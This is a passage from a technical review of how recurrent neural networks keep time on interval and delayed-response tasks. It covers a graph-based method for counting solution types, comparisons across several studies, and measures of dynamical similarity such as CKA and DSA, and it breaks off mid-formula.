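The early Go in the shared-path network is weaker evidence for a shared path. It shows that the path from Ready leads to Go by itself, but Set could still send the state to Go by a separate route. The two routes converge in the plot of activity, where paths that are far apart in phase space can appear to overlap. However, Turner and colleagues classified the networks using a graph method that compares states along every axis, and they also found that this network uses the same trajectory for both intervals.

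Someone describing the task in words would probably say that Go should come only after Set, and that an interval of 90 steps requires a delay of 90 steps. The shared-path network breaks the first rule and an ideal loop breaks the second, but neither failure affects the training loss.

Adding a few trials without Set to the training set would rule out the early Go. On such a trial, an unwanted Go pulse would cause an error of 0.025, the same as a missing pulse causes on an ordinary trial. If one trial in a hundred had no Set, these errors alone would raise the average error to 0.00025, above the stopping threshold. A loop network that stayed silent while it waited would not make this error. The shared path therefore counts as a solution only because the training set includes no trials without Set.

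### Limit cycles and shared paths in two other tasks

The second task, delayed discrimination, requires a network to remember the strength of one pulse until a second arrives, instead of measuring time. The network receives two pulses with strengths between 2 and 10, separated by a variable delay of up to 24 steps. Fifteen steps later, it has to produce a pulse whose sign indicates which was stronger.

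In one example network, the state moves to a different slow point for each strength and stays near it. In the other, it moves onto a different limit cycle for each strength and keeps circling, so the cycle it is on identifies the strength. Because the delay varies, the second pulse can arrive at any phase of the cycle, and the comparison has to come out the same at every phase. In the loop network for interval reproduction, by contrast, the phase carries the information.

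Both networks perform well on the trained trials, where the output of the network with limit cycles doesn't reveal that its state is circling. Its output began to oscillate when Turner and colleagues used stronger pulses and longer delays. Kurtkaya and colleagues found that a minor change to a task can favour one mechanism over the other. When they added just 30 milliseconds after the response in their delayed-response task, most networks learned limit cycles instead of fixed points, with similar performance.

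The third task, interval discrimination, requires a network to compare two intervals of 10 to 30 steps. The first runs from the start of the trial to a pulse, and the second from that pulse to another. Turner and colleagues made each pulse two steps long. They required a two-step response 15 steps after the second pulse, and the sign of the response indicated which interval was longer.

One example network times both intervals along the same trajectory. The paper's main text compares it to the loop network, but the figure caption compares it to the shared-path network, which fits this description. If both intervals follow exactly the same path, only the state's position on that path records the first interval's length.

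The network could then compare the intervals much as the shared-path network reproduces one. If the first interval lasts 20 steps, the first pulse would put the state 20 steps before some marker on the path. When the second pulse arrives, the state will be short of the marker if the second interval is shorter than 20 steps, and past it if the interval is longer. The first pulse has to reverse the order of the states, as Set does in interval reproduction.

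The other example network has oscillating activity and uses separate trajectories for the two intervals. The two networks respond very differently to intervals longer than any they were trained on, but Turner and colleagues found it harder in this task to relate these responses to the trajectories' shapes.

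## Reducing a network to a graph and counting the solution types

Turner and colleagues wrote an algorithm to sort the 400 networks trained on each task, because sorting them by eye, from plots like those of the two example clocks, would be slow and hard to reproduce. The algorithm reduces each network to a small directed graph, in which each node stands for a region of phase space and each arrow, or edge, stands for a way of getting from one region to another. Two networks belong to the same solution type if their graphs match.

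### Why a list of fixed points is not enough

Researchers more often summarise a network by its fixed points. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) also builds a graph for each network, but with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. This suits memory tasks, where the state can stay at a fixed point for as long as the network has to remember something, but in a timing task the state has to keep changing. Suppose a network rests at one fixed point before Ready, follows a path to Go and then returns to the same fixed point. A list of its fixed points has one entry and leaves out the path that does the timing. A network with separate paths for the two intervals could have the same list.

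Some systems have no fixed points. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) describes one whose state circles at a constant rate while its distance from the centre settles at either 1 or 3. The two resulting loops are stable limit cycles, which a search for fixed points would miss.

A transient can also be very long without a fixed point causing it. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, illustrate this with the equation dx/dt = μ + x². If μ is negative, there are two fixed points. They merge at μ = 0 and vanish when μ is positive, but the state still slows down where they used to be. With μ = 0.01, it takes about 29 units of time to get from −1 to 1 and spends 25 of them between −0.3 and 0.3. A search for slow points would find this spot, because the speed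 has a minimum there, but it would find nothing on a path that the state follows at a steady speed, as in the idealised clocks.

Turner (2022) adds two practical objections in *Reduced dynamics*: fixed points are generally hard to find, and finding them requires knowing all of a network's connections.

### From trajectories to a graph

The algorithm builds a large graph and then shrinks it:

1. Start the network in a chosen state and let it run without input. The successive states become a chain of nodes, each labelled with the network's output at that moment.
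2. Inject a pulse at each point where the task permits one, and record the state that it produces.
3. From each new state, let the network run without input until it enters a cycle or nearly stops.
4. Connect the resulting branch to the graph with an edge that stands for the pulse, and merge it with an earlier branch if the two converge.
5. Compress the graph with local rules until no rule applies.

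Turner and colleagues allowed one Ready and one Set per trial in the interval task. Without this limit, the algorithm could inject Ready, Set or nothing at every step, which would give about 3.5 billion possible input sequences after 20 steps. The periods without a pulse can still be longer than in training, so the graph also covers late and missing Set pulses. This adds little computation for a network on a limit cycle, because its state only revisits earlier positions.

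To decide whether two branches converge, the algorithm compares pairs of states, one from each branch, using the score

score = 2‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (v₁ + v₂)

Here ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the distance between the two states in phase space, and v₁ and v₂ are their speeds, the distances each will move in its next step. The score is therefore the distance between the states, measured in steps at their average speed. If two states are 0.03 apart and move by 0.10 and 0.14 per step, the score is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25, or a quarter of a step. If they moved ten times more slowly, the same distance would give a score of 2.5.

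Two paths can pass close to each other and then separate, so the algorithm looks for low scores along a run of successive steps. If the new branch could join several others, it joins the one it meets earliest. Branches that end in a cycle can merge only with other cycles.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use a stricter rule. They trained recurrent networks to report whether a stream of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far, and extracted a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Two input sequences lead to the same state of the automaton only if they leave the network with the same internal activity. The network must then respond identically to anything that follows. An automaton for the interval task would need dozens of states under this rule, because the network has to tell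 dozens of elapsed times apart.

Turner and colleagues' graphs are much smaller because of the last step, compression. Each compression rule applies to a pattern of up to four nodes and depends on which nodes are silent rather than having an output, and which edges have an input. A chain of 30 silent states that lead only to one another can shrink to a single node. Each node in the finished graph represents all the states that have the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, given the inputs.

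### Reading the graphs of the two clocks

The table gives simplified graphs for the loop network and the shared-path network. Each row shows where an edge leads.

| Starting node | Input | Loop network | Shared-path network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Ready | Silent node A | Silent node A |
| Silent node A | None | Back to A | Go |
| Silent node A | Set | Silent node B | Back to A |
| Silent node B | None | Go | (no such node) |

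An edge that leads back to its own node is a self-loop, and its meaning depends on the input. In the loop network, the self-loop has no input, so the state can stay in A indefinitely by going round the limit cycle. Only a Set pulse can move the state out of A, so the graph predicts that Go will come only after Set, however late Set is.

In the shared-path network, the self-loop is a Set edge, because Set moves the state to another point on the path and the whole path belongs to one node. The edge without input leads from A to the output node Go, so the graph predicts the vertical line of early Go pulses in the extrapolation test.

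Turner and colleagues point out that the loop network's graph also has an edge for its response to another Set after Go. The algorithm injects only one Set per trial, so this edge probably comes from merging. If the state after Go converges with a stretch where the algorithm has already tested the response to Set, the merged branch includes that response.

The graphs for delayed discrimination are larger because a pulse can have many strengths and each counts as a different input. They keep enough detail to show any limit cycles and how a network compares the two pulses.

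### How many types there are

Turner and colleagues applied the algorithm to all 400 vanilla networks on each task. The numbers of networks below follow from their percentages.

| Task | Most common types | Networks of these types | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% (372) | 28 |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% (352) | 48 |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% (276) | 124 |

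The paper shows the number of networks of each type only in a bar chart. For interval reproduction, the chart's axis runs to 250, so a single type probably accounts for more than half of the 400 networks. Identical training settings therefore lead to different solutions of this task, but some are much more common than others. The axes for the other two tasks run only to 140 and 100.

Turner and colleagues write that the networks contain "only a few different graphs". This is fair for interval reproduction but understates the variety in delayed discrimination, which has at least twelve types. The eight most common types there average fewer than 35 networks each, so the eighth has at most 34, and no rarer type can have more. The other 124 networks must therefore fall into at least four further types.

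Delayed discrimination does not necessarily allow more algorithms than the timing tasks, though. Its graphs are less compressed, so two networks can differ in more details. Coarser rules might reduce its count, just as finer rules might split the four main types for interval reproduction.

### How the method affects the counts

The merge threshold is the most obvious setting to question. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the state moves 0.1 per step, and the path after Set runs alongside the earlier path, 0.03 away. The score is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, so the paths merge and the graph has a Set self-loop. In another network with the same step size but a gap of 0.06, the score is 0.6, so Set leads to a separate node. The two networks would count as different types even if they behaved almost identically.

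A threshold below about 0.5 causes a different problem, because it could keep apart two runs along exactly the same path. The network's state is only defined at whole steps, so the two runs can be half a step out of phase, and their closest states then have a score of about 0.5.

Near a fixed point, the score alone can also fail to merge two states at any reasonable threshold, even though they end up in the same place. If the states approach the point from opposite sides, each covering a tenth of its remaining distance per step, their score stays at 20 however close they get, because their speeds shrink in proportion to the gap between them.

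Turner and colleagues say the threshold is adjustable and that a lower value gives a more detailed picture, but they do not give the value they used or report the counts at other values. User-chosen thresholds are common in work that extracts graphs from networks. For example, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) merges states whenever a similarity score falls below a number the user chooses. Repeating the interval study's count over a range of thresholds would show how much the count depends on the threshold.

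Compression also discards durations. The graph of the shared-path network shows that Set returns the state to the path, but not where on the path. A network in which Set always moved the state to the same position would produce Go after the same delay every time and fail the task, yet it could have the same graph. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the logic of interval reproduction is not visible in these graphs. The graphs can be used to sort networks already known to perform the task, but they are not enough on their own to explain how a network measures an interval.

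Turner describes a version of this reduction in which the user chooses the compression criteria and can keep the durations. *One dimensional approximations of neuronal dynamics reveal computational strategy* (Brennan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) also condenses neural activity into a set of interlocking one-dimensional trajectories, and its models accurately predict future activity. A graph without durations can't make such predictions, because it does not specify when the state will reach the next node.

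The graphs also don't show why a delay occurs. A silent node looks the same whether the state crosses it at a steady speed or slows down where a fixed point has vanished. Koch and Nandan developed software to identify the second kind of delay and distinguish it from others, such as slowing near a saddle point. Such tools are still scarce compared with those for fixed points and limit cycles.

Finally, the algorithm explores only the states that permitted inputs can reach. Two networks with the same graph might respond differently to two Ready pulses in a row, or to a disturbance that pushes the state off its usual path. Turner and colleagues accept this limit because they could not explore all of phase space. Dabholkar and Barak later addressed part of the problem by training a second neural network to locate the boundaries between basins of attraction. In a 64-unit network that stores one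 bit, they used these boundaries to find a small push that flips the bit. Two networks with the same graph could differ in how large a push they need.

### Types that differ only after Go

Two of the four common solution types for interval reproduction have similar dynamics during the trained intervals and differ only after Go. If the algorithm's job is just to turn one interval into an equal delay, both types use the same algorithm, because that job is finished by Go. Turner and colleagues' criterion also includes responses to unfamiliar inputs, and under it the two types are different solutions.

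Turner and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a network's type from its activity on trained trials, and it confused these two types. This is weak evidence that the types are the same, because the classifier received measurements only from the intervals between Ready and Set and between Set and Go. The trained trials continue after Go, and activity in that period may distinguish the two types.

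Computer scientists face the same difficulty with ordinary programs. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can use repeated subtraction or division. The two versions take different numbers of steps, but most mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm. Someone running the program on a slow machine may have good reason to distinguish them. Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes call for different notions of sameness.

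If the purpose is to model single trials of the interval task, each starting from a state of all zeros as in training, what happens after Go has no effect on the next trial, and it is reasonable to count the pair as one type. If trials follow one another without a reset, each trial starts from the state in which the previous one ended. A network that responds to a stray Set after Go could then make errors that a network of the other type avoids, so the distinction matters.

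A count of solution types can also allow for degrees of similarity. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define whether two networks share an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They tested their measure on six hand-designed methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. On a scale where 1 means two methods are indistinguishable, the average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. The measure distinguished the six methods and also reflected their division into two families.

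The after-Go pair could also be two variants of one family. Interval reproduction would then have three common types instead of four, still covering 93% of the networks. If Turner and colleagues list the types in order of frequency, the pair are the two most common types, and together they would include at least 186 of the 400 networks. Either way, the loop network and the shared-path network would be different types, because only the shared-path network produces Go without waiting for Set.

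## Ramps, oscillations and limit cycles in other timing networks

The 400-network experiment comes from a single group, so the variety it found could be specific to its tasks or training settings. Other researchers have also found that networks with equal performance keep time in different ways, but their networks often differ in more than the random seed. Some started from weights drawn in a different way, and others learned a different version of the task. Differences in dynamics are due to the seed only if they remain when the task and the method of drawing initial weights are the same.

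### How a network can keep time

A clock needs some part of the network's state to keep changing predictably. The simplest example is a ramp, in which activity rises or falls steadily and the network responds when it reaches a certain level. In principle, one neuron can time a whole interval like this. But a ramp becomes unreliable once it flattens. Suppose a unit starts at 1 and loses 2% of its activity per step. After 50 steps it is at 0.36 and falling by 0.007 per step, so an error of 0.005 in reading its level shifts the response by less than a step. After 150 steps it is at 0.05 and falling by 0.001 per step, so the same error shifts the response by about five steps. A rising ramp has the same problem when tanh levels off near 1.

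An oscillation tracks time by its phase, as in the loop network of the interval study. Because the phase repeats every cycle, it cannot by itself distinguish times a full cycle apart. A network can count cycles only if something else also changes from one cycle to the next, such as the amplitude of a decaying oscillation, but on a limit cycle only the phase changes.

In a sequence, units become active one after another, and the active unit indicates the time. A sequence can only time an interval that ends before it does. If each of 50 units is active for four steps in turn, the sequence lasts 200 steps, and timing a longer interval requires more units or slower ones. A network can have both a sequence and a limit cycle, because a sequence is a pattern across individual units and a limit cycle is a path of the whole state. Kurtkaya and colleagues found sequences during the trial in networks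 with slow points and in networks with limit cycles.

A network with a steady input can also produce different intervals by changing how fast its state moves along one trajectory, as the monkeys' frontal cortex appears to do. Any error in the speed then causes a timing error that grows with the interval. If the state moves 5% too fast, a 3-second interval ends about 0.14 seconds early and a 6-second interval about 0.29 seconds early.

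### The same outputs with a different cue

The way a task signals an interval can affect how a network times it. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, trained networks to produce an output that began to rise halfway through an interval of 3 or 6 seconds and peaked at its end. In one version of the task, the level of a steady input indicated the interval throughout the trial. In the other, a half-second pulse arrived on one of two input channels, one for each interval. Twenty networks learned each version, all with the same 200-unit architecture, training method and stopping rule.

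To find out how the networks kept time, Zhou and colleagues took each moment of the short trial and looked for the most similar state in the long trial. If the short trial's state at 1 second matches the long trial's state at 2 seconds, and its state at 2 seconds matches the one at 4, the network follows the same trajectory at half the speed in the long trial. If each state matches the one at the same time in the long trial, both trials start the same way and the long one continues for longer. If there is no orderly match, the network uses separate trajectories for the two intervals.

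They applied a similar test to each unit. With the steady cue, more than half of the units had the same activity pattern in both trials, stretched in the long one. With the brief cues, more than half had unrelated patterns in the two trials. Although the required output was a ramp, relatively few units ramped in either version, and most of the activity looked like a sequence.

The two groups of networks also responded differently to unfamiliar cues. When Zhou and colleagues set the steady input to a level between the two trained ones, the networks produced an intermediate interval. When they mixed the two brief cues, the networks produced an interval close to one of the trained ones. The type of cue affected how steeply the intervals changed from short to long much more than the seed did. The difference in steepness between the groups was about three times the standard deviation among networks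 trained on the same version, judging by the test statistic that Zhou and colleagues report.

The networks trained with brief cues couldn't produce intermediate intervals, but with added noise their timing was more consistent than that of the networks trained with steady cues. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the steady cue with a brief one whose level still indicated the interval, the networks again tended to produce one of the trained intervals. The cue therefore has to last for the networks to produce intermediate intervals.

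This makes it risky to compare networks across studies. Two networks that produce the same output may keep time differently just because one received a steady input. The interval study doesn't have this problem, since all its networks received the same brief pulses.

### Two ways of drawing the starting weights

Researchers commonly draw a network's starting weights in one of two ways. With random normal weights, each connection is drawn independently from a bell curve. With orthogonal weights, the connections form a matrix that rotates or reflects the network's state without changing its length. Two networks that start from different kinds of weights differ in more than their random seed, even if their training is otherwise identical.

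In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, Jarne and Laje (2019) trained 50-unit tanh networks on seven tasks, with 20 networks of each kind per task. Four of the tasks were logical operations on input pulses, such as AND, where the output should switch on only if both inputs receive a pulse. The other three were storing one bit, repeating a pulse after 20 milliseconds, and producing a 30 Hz oscillation in response to a pulse. Jarne and Laje identified the dynamics from plots of the activity on its first three principal components and from the eigenvalues of the trained weight matrix.

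Some networks have fixed points and others have limit cycles, even though they produce the same output. In one AND network, the state settles at a fixed point whichever inputs receive a pulse. In another, the state follows a limit cycle when only one input receives a pulse, while the output correctly stays off. One of the memory networks has a fixed point for the "on" state and a limit cycle for the "off" state.

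The oscillation task was the exception, because every network that learned it used a limit cycle. Training succeeded for 90% of the orthogonal initializations and 65% of the random normal ones, which gave 31 networks. Their agreement is not very surprising, since a network at rest can't produce an oscillating output. The networks could in principle have used a slowly decaying oscillation, but none did.

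The starting weights also affected whether a network learned at all. For the NOT operation, training succeeded for 90% of the orthogonal starts but only 45% of the random normal ones. Any comparison of the trained networks' dynamics therefore leaves out more than half of the random normal group. Jarne and Laje give these success rates for each kind of start but not how many networks used fixed points or limit cycles, so their results don't separate the effect of the seed from that of the starting scheme.

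Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, returned to this comparison with networks of 100 units and tasks that emphasize timing more. They trained 10 networks of each kind on each of eight tasks, for a total of 160 networks. In the simplest task, a network must wait for a fixed delay after a pulse and then report whether the pulse was positive or negative. In others, the height of the pulse or the gap between two pulses indicates how long to wait. In three more, the network must add up a noisy signal over time and report whether the total is positive or negative.

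In the tasks that didn't require adding up a noisy signal, some networks oscillated during the delay, and others had activity that ramped or slowly decayed. Oscillation was slightly more common, but both groups of networks performed similarly. In the three tasks that required adding up a signal, all the networks oscillated, at frequencies that varied between networks.

Jarne and colleagues told the two kinds of activity apart by plotting it and examining the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights. A real dominant eigenvalue suggests ramping or decay, and a complex pair suggests oscillation. The eigenvalues describe the dynamics well only near a fixed point, so the activity plots are more direct evidence.

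The activity in these networks settled at a fixed point after the response, so the oscillations are not limit cycles. This explains how some networks could represent elapsed time by the number of cycles completed, which would be impossible on a limit cycle.

Orthogonal starting weights made oscillation more likely, probably because an orthogonal matrix mostly rotates the network's state at first. They did not guarantee oscillation, so networks with the same kind of starting weights must sometimes have learned different dynamics, which suggests that the seed alone has an effect. The size of that effect is unclear because the paper describes the proportions only in words.

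It is also unclear why adding up a signal should lead to oscillation. Jarne and colleagues suggest that tasks with a fixed response time favour oscillation, while tasks with a variable delay favour ramps and decay. This fits two of the three tasks but not the third, in which a cue varies the length of time from trial to trial and all the networks still oscillated.

### Twenty networks that differ only in their seed

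*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* tests the effect of the random seed more cleanly, because its main experiment varies nothing else. Its 20 networks each have 100 neurons and learn to produce four rhythms, at 4–7, 8–13, 14–29 and 30–50 Hz. A brief pulse on one of four input channels selects the rhythm for the next 4.5 seconds. The output is the average activity of all the neurons, and the loss depends only on how much of the output's power lies in the right frequency band. Training also adjusts each neuron's time constant, which determines how quickly its activity can change.

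All 20 networks learned the task almost equally well. In nearly all of them, the slowest rhythm involved most of the neurons, while the fastest depended on a small group with short time constants. The researchers confirmed this by holding some neurons at their average activity, which stopped those neurons from oscillating. Holding the fastest 10% of neurons eliminated both faster rhythms in a typical network. Holding the slowest 10% left the fastest rhythm with 96% of its power and the next fastest with 79%.

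Other features depended on the seed. One was how far two rhythms relied on the same neurons, which the researchers measured by correlating the neurons' amplitudes in one rhythm with their amplitudes in the other. For the two fastest rhythms, this correlation ranged from 0.46 in one network to 0.92 in another, and renumbering the neurons would not change it. Networks whose neurons were typically slower tended to use more of the same neurons for both rhythms, perhaps because they had fewer fast ones to divide up, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.45).

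The networks also varied in how they switched between a given pair of rhythms. They could do so in at least three ways, often in combination:

- **Using different neurons.** One group of neurons becomes less active and another takes over.
- **Shifting the average activity.** The same neurons oscillate around a different average level, where the dynamics have a different natural frequency. In one network that the researchers examined closely, the state spiralled away from an unstable fixed point at 27.7 Hz for one rhythm and from another at 34.4 Hz for the next.
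- **Changing the neurons' relative timing.** Two neurons that oscillate equally strongly but in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so a rhythm can disappear from the output while individual neurons keep producing it.

These are real differences in how the networks work, but they are smaller than the difference between a limit cycle and a path that ends in a response. Every network sustains an oscillation for seconds after its input ends, as the task requires. By the interval study's criterion, some of the 20 networks might well count as the same type.

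### Slow points and limit cycles in 80,000 networks

In the largest of these studies, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained about 80,000 networks. Most of them learned a task in which one of two cues appears for 30 milliseconds and, after a delay, the network must respond on the matching output channel for 50 milliseconds. These networks had 100 neurons each. The team varied the delay from 0 to 400 milliseconds and the learning rate over a wide range. For the basic task, they trained 100 networks with different seeds at each combination of delay and learning rate, or 63,000 in total.

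To identify the dynamics, Kurtkaya and colleagues ran each trained network for nine times the length of the trial, because the two mechanisms clearly differ only after the trial ends. They projected the activity onto its first two principal components and calculated how much of the variation in the resulting correlations was at low frequencies. They classified a network as having a limit cycle if this share was less than half, and as having slow points otherwise.

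This test assigns every successful network to one of two classes, but the classes can overlap. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a network whose activity slows near slow points during the delay but eventually settles on a limit cycle. Classifying it as only a slow-point network or only a limit-cycle network would leave out part of how it works.

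Longer delays favoured limit cycles, and Kurtkaya and colleagues used two simple models to explain why. Their slow-point model is the equation that Koch and Nandan use for a vanished fixed point, dx/dt = x² + r, where r is now a small positive number that training adjusts. Starting from x = 0, the state shoots off after a time π/(2√r), which triggers the response. Their limit-cycle model goes round at a rate of r cycles per unit of time and responds after half a cycle, at time 1/(2r). For a delay T, the two models therefore need these values:

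- slow point: r = π²/(4T²)
- limit cycle: r = 1/(2T)

Doubling the delay requires dividing r by four in the slow-point model but only by two in the limit-cycle model. In both, a training step that makes r much too small delays the response until after the trial has ended. The loss is then flat, so gradient descent has no direction to follow and training stops. At long delays, a smaller error in r is enough to cause this in the slow-point model, so that model needs smaller training steps. Doubling the delay lowers the highest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles. The trained networks roughly matched this, with factors of about 17 and 7.

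As a result, the networks fell into three regimes. With short delays and low learning rates, both mechanisms appeared. With longer delays or higher learning rates, the successful networks used only limit cycles, and when the delay or learning rate was increased further, training failed. The seed can determine which mechanism a network learns only in the first regime, but in the others it can still determine whether the network learns at all. For example, with a delay of 180 milliseconds and a learning rate of 0.1, one seed led to a limit cycle and another to failure.

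Requiring silence after the response favoured limit cycles in the simpler delayed-response task. When Kurtkaya and colleagues trained another 6,300 networks here with 50 milliseconds of required silence, none used slow points. This is probably because a slow-point network tends to come to rest with its output still on, whereas a limit cycle carries the state onwards and turns the output off again. Seeds that would have led to different mechanisms without this requirement therefore led to the same one.

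### How comparable the studies are

Each row of the table is one of the studies above.

| Task | Networks per group differing only in seed | What else varied | Effect of the seed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two intervals, steady or brief cue | 20 | Cue | Much smaller than that of the cue |
| Logic, memory, delay and oscillation | 20 | Task, starting scheme | Not separated from the starting scheme |
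| Delayed decisions | 10 | Task, starting scheme | Oscillation or ramping and decay, without counts |
| Switching between rhythms | 20 | Nothing | Which neurons the rhythms share and how the network switches |
| Delayed response to a cue | 100, or 20 with silence after the response | Delay, learning rate, silence after the response | Slow points or limit cycles, but only in some conditions |

The studies agree that networks can perform a timing task well using several kinds of dynamics. The evidence that the seed alone can determine which kind a network learns is weaker. It is strongest for rhythm switching, where the differences are relatively subtle, and for delayed responses, where slow points and limit cycles are clearly different mechanisms. The differences are also large in the work on starting weights, but it is uncertain how many of them come from the seed.

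The seed also matters less in some tasks than in others. Networks trained to produce an oscillating output learned only limit cycles, as did networks trained to stay silent after a response. The networks in the interval study learned several types of dynamics because their task allows more than one, and a slightly different version of the task might not.

The proportions from different studies also cannot be combined, because the studies differ in their definitions and their standards for success. "Oscillating" means a temporary fluctuation in the work on delayed decisions but a permanent limit cycle in the work on delayed responses, where a network that fluctuates only temporarily could be classified as having slow points. Kurtkaya and colleagues accepted networks with an average accuracy of 0.8, while networks in the interval study needed an error small enough to rule out most one-step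 mistakes.

The smaller studies could also have missed rare solutions. If 5% of networks learn a particular solution, a group of 20 will not include it more than a third of the time, and a group of 10 about 60% of the time. In the interval study, 7% of the 400 networks fell outside the four common types, and a study of 10 or 20 networks might not have found any of these uncommon networks.

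## Measuring how far two networks' dynamics differ

A distance measure can compare any two networks without sorting them into types, whose boundaries differ between studies. It also shows how far apart the networks are, which sorting doesn't. For example, it could show that two networks with limit cycles are close together while a third, with slow points, is far from both. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* cites a review that found well over 30 such measures in use.

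Any useful measure should assign a distance of zero to two networks that differ only in how their units are numbered. Most measures also ignore other differences, some of which matter for timing.

### Comparing the shape of the activity

One approach directly compares the two networks' recorded activity on the same trials. It puts their states in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each time step of each trial and a column for each unit, so matching rows hold the two networks' states at the same moment of the same trial. It subtracts each column's average before comparing the tables.

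Linear predictivity is the share of the variance (R²) in one network's activity that a linear regression on the other's activity can explain. It depends on which network is used to predict the other. Suppose that, over whole circuits of φ, one network's activity traces a circle, (cos φ, sin φ), while the other's consists only of cos φ. The first network predicts the second perfectly, so R² is 1. In the opposite direction, R² is 0.5, because cos φ cannot linearly predict sin φ, which accounts for half the circle's variance.

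Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, use this asymmetry to test models of brain activity on simulated data. They predict the model's internal activity from the true system's. A low score means the model contains activity with no linear counterpart in the true system, which can happen even if the model reproduces the recordings almost perfectly. Neither of two trained networks is the true system, so it makes sense to report both directions when comparing them.

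Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) treats the two networks symmetrically. It keeps the leading principal components of each network's activity, often enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. It then finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activity is as strongly correlated as possible, and averages the correlations.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also treats them symmetrically. Its linear form is

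CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables match after a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale. SVCCA ignores uneven stretching too. A circle and an ellipse three times as long as it is wide have an SVCCA score of 1 but a CKA of 0.78.

These scores can be misleading when a few directions account for most of the variance. Suppose two networks share a signal with variance 100, and each also has its own unrelated signal with variance 1. Their CKA is 0.9999. SVCCA gives 0.5 if it keeps both directions. With a 99% variance cutoff, it keeps only the shared signal, which accounts for 99.01% of the variance, and gives 1. The small signals could still drive the output. In the interval task, the output is zero except during the five steps of Go, so the direction the readout uses may account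 for little of the variance.

All three measures also ignore the order of the time steps, so shuffling the rows of both tables in the same way leaves every score unchanged. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, point out that the dependence of each state on earlier ones defines a dynamical system. Matching the rows by time captures some of this dependence indirectly, but it can also hide a similarity. If one network's state rotates by 10 degrees per step and another's by 20, then over 36 steps their CKA, SVCCA and R² are all zero, even though both states move steadily around the same circle.

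### Fixed points and the motion around them

Fixed-point analysis instead starts from a network's equations. Sussillo and Barak's search takes many of the states the network visits and, from each, uses gradient descent to find nearby states that change more slowly. This gives a list of fixed points and slow points.

The next step is to find out what happens close to each fixed point. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts a small displacement from the fixed point into the displacement one step later. For the networks in the interval study, it is

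J = D W

where D is a diagonal matrix with an entry 1 − hᵢ² for each unit i, the slope of tanh at that unit's activity hᵢ. For the single unit with a weight of 2, J is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at the two stable points near 0.96 and −0.96. A small displacement therefore doubles in one step at zero but shrinks to about a sixth near either stable point.

With more units, the eigenvalues of J describe the motion. If a real eigenvalue is 0.98, a displacement in its direction halves in about 34 steps. If a complex pair has size 0.9 and angle 12 degrees, the state spirals inwards, circling once every 30 steps while its distance from the fixed point shrinks by a tenth at each step. The fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size.

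Two networks are similar by this method if they have the same number of fixed points, with the same stability and similar eigenvalues. The positions of the points don't matter, and any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

A list of fixed points leaves out the path or loop that does the timing, and it can also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues note that a search method different from Sussillo and Barak's found a rather different set of fixed points. Running the network forward generally misses saddle points, because almost no starting state ends at one. Unstable limit cycles are even harder to find because their period is usually unknown. Two networks' lists may therefore differ because of the searches rather than the dynamics.

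### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a linear rule for how each network's recorded activity changes over time and then compares the rules. DSA needs only states recorded at regular intervals, not the networks' equations or matched time steps.

A linear rule can describe nonlinear motion if it acts on enough measurements of the state. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². The x² term makes this nonlinear. But x² itself shrinks to 0.81 of its value at each step, so with z = x² as a third coordinate the rule becomes

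x → 0.9x,  y → 0.5y + z,  z → 0.81z

which is linear and exact. The Koopman operator generalises this idea. It acts on all possible measurements of a system and is always linear, but most systems need infinitely many measurements, so in practice one has to approximate it.

DSA gets its extra measurements from the recent past, in four steps:

1. Replace each recorded state with a longer list that also contains the states at several earlier steps. This is called a delay embedding.
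2. Keep the r directions in which these lists vary most, and rescale them to have equal variance.
3. Use least squares to fit an r-by-r matrix A, the linear operator, that best predicts each point from the one before.
4. Compute the distance between the two networks' operators after aligning them as closely as possible.

Delays help because a single measurement may not determine the next one. If x follows a cosine that advances by 10 degrees per step, its present value alone does not show whether it is rising or falling. Two successive values are enough to determine the next, since x(t+1) = 1.97x(t) − x(t−1). With enough delays, one can in principle reconstruct the whole state from measurements of only part of it.

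The distance in the last step is

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

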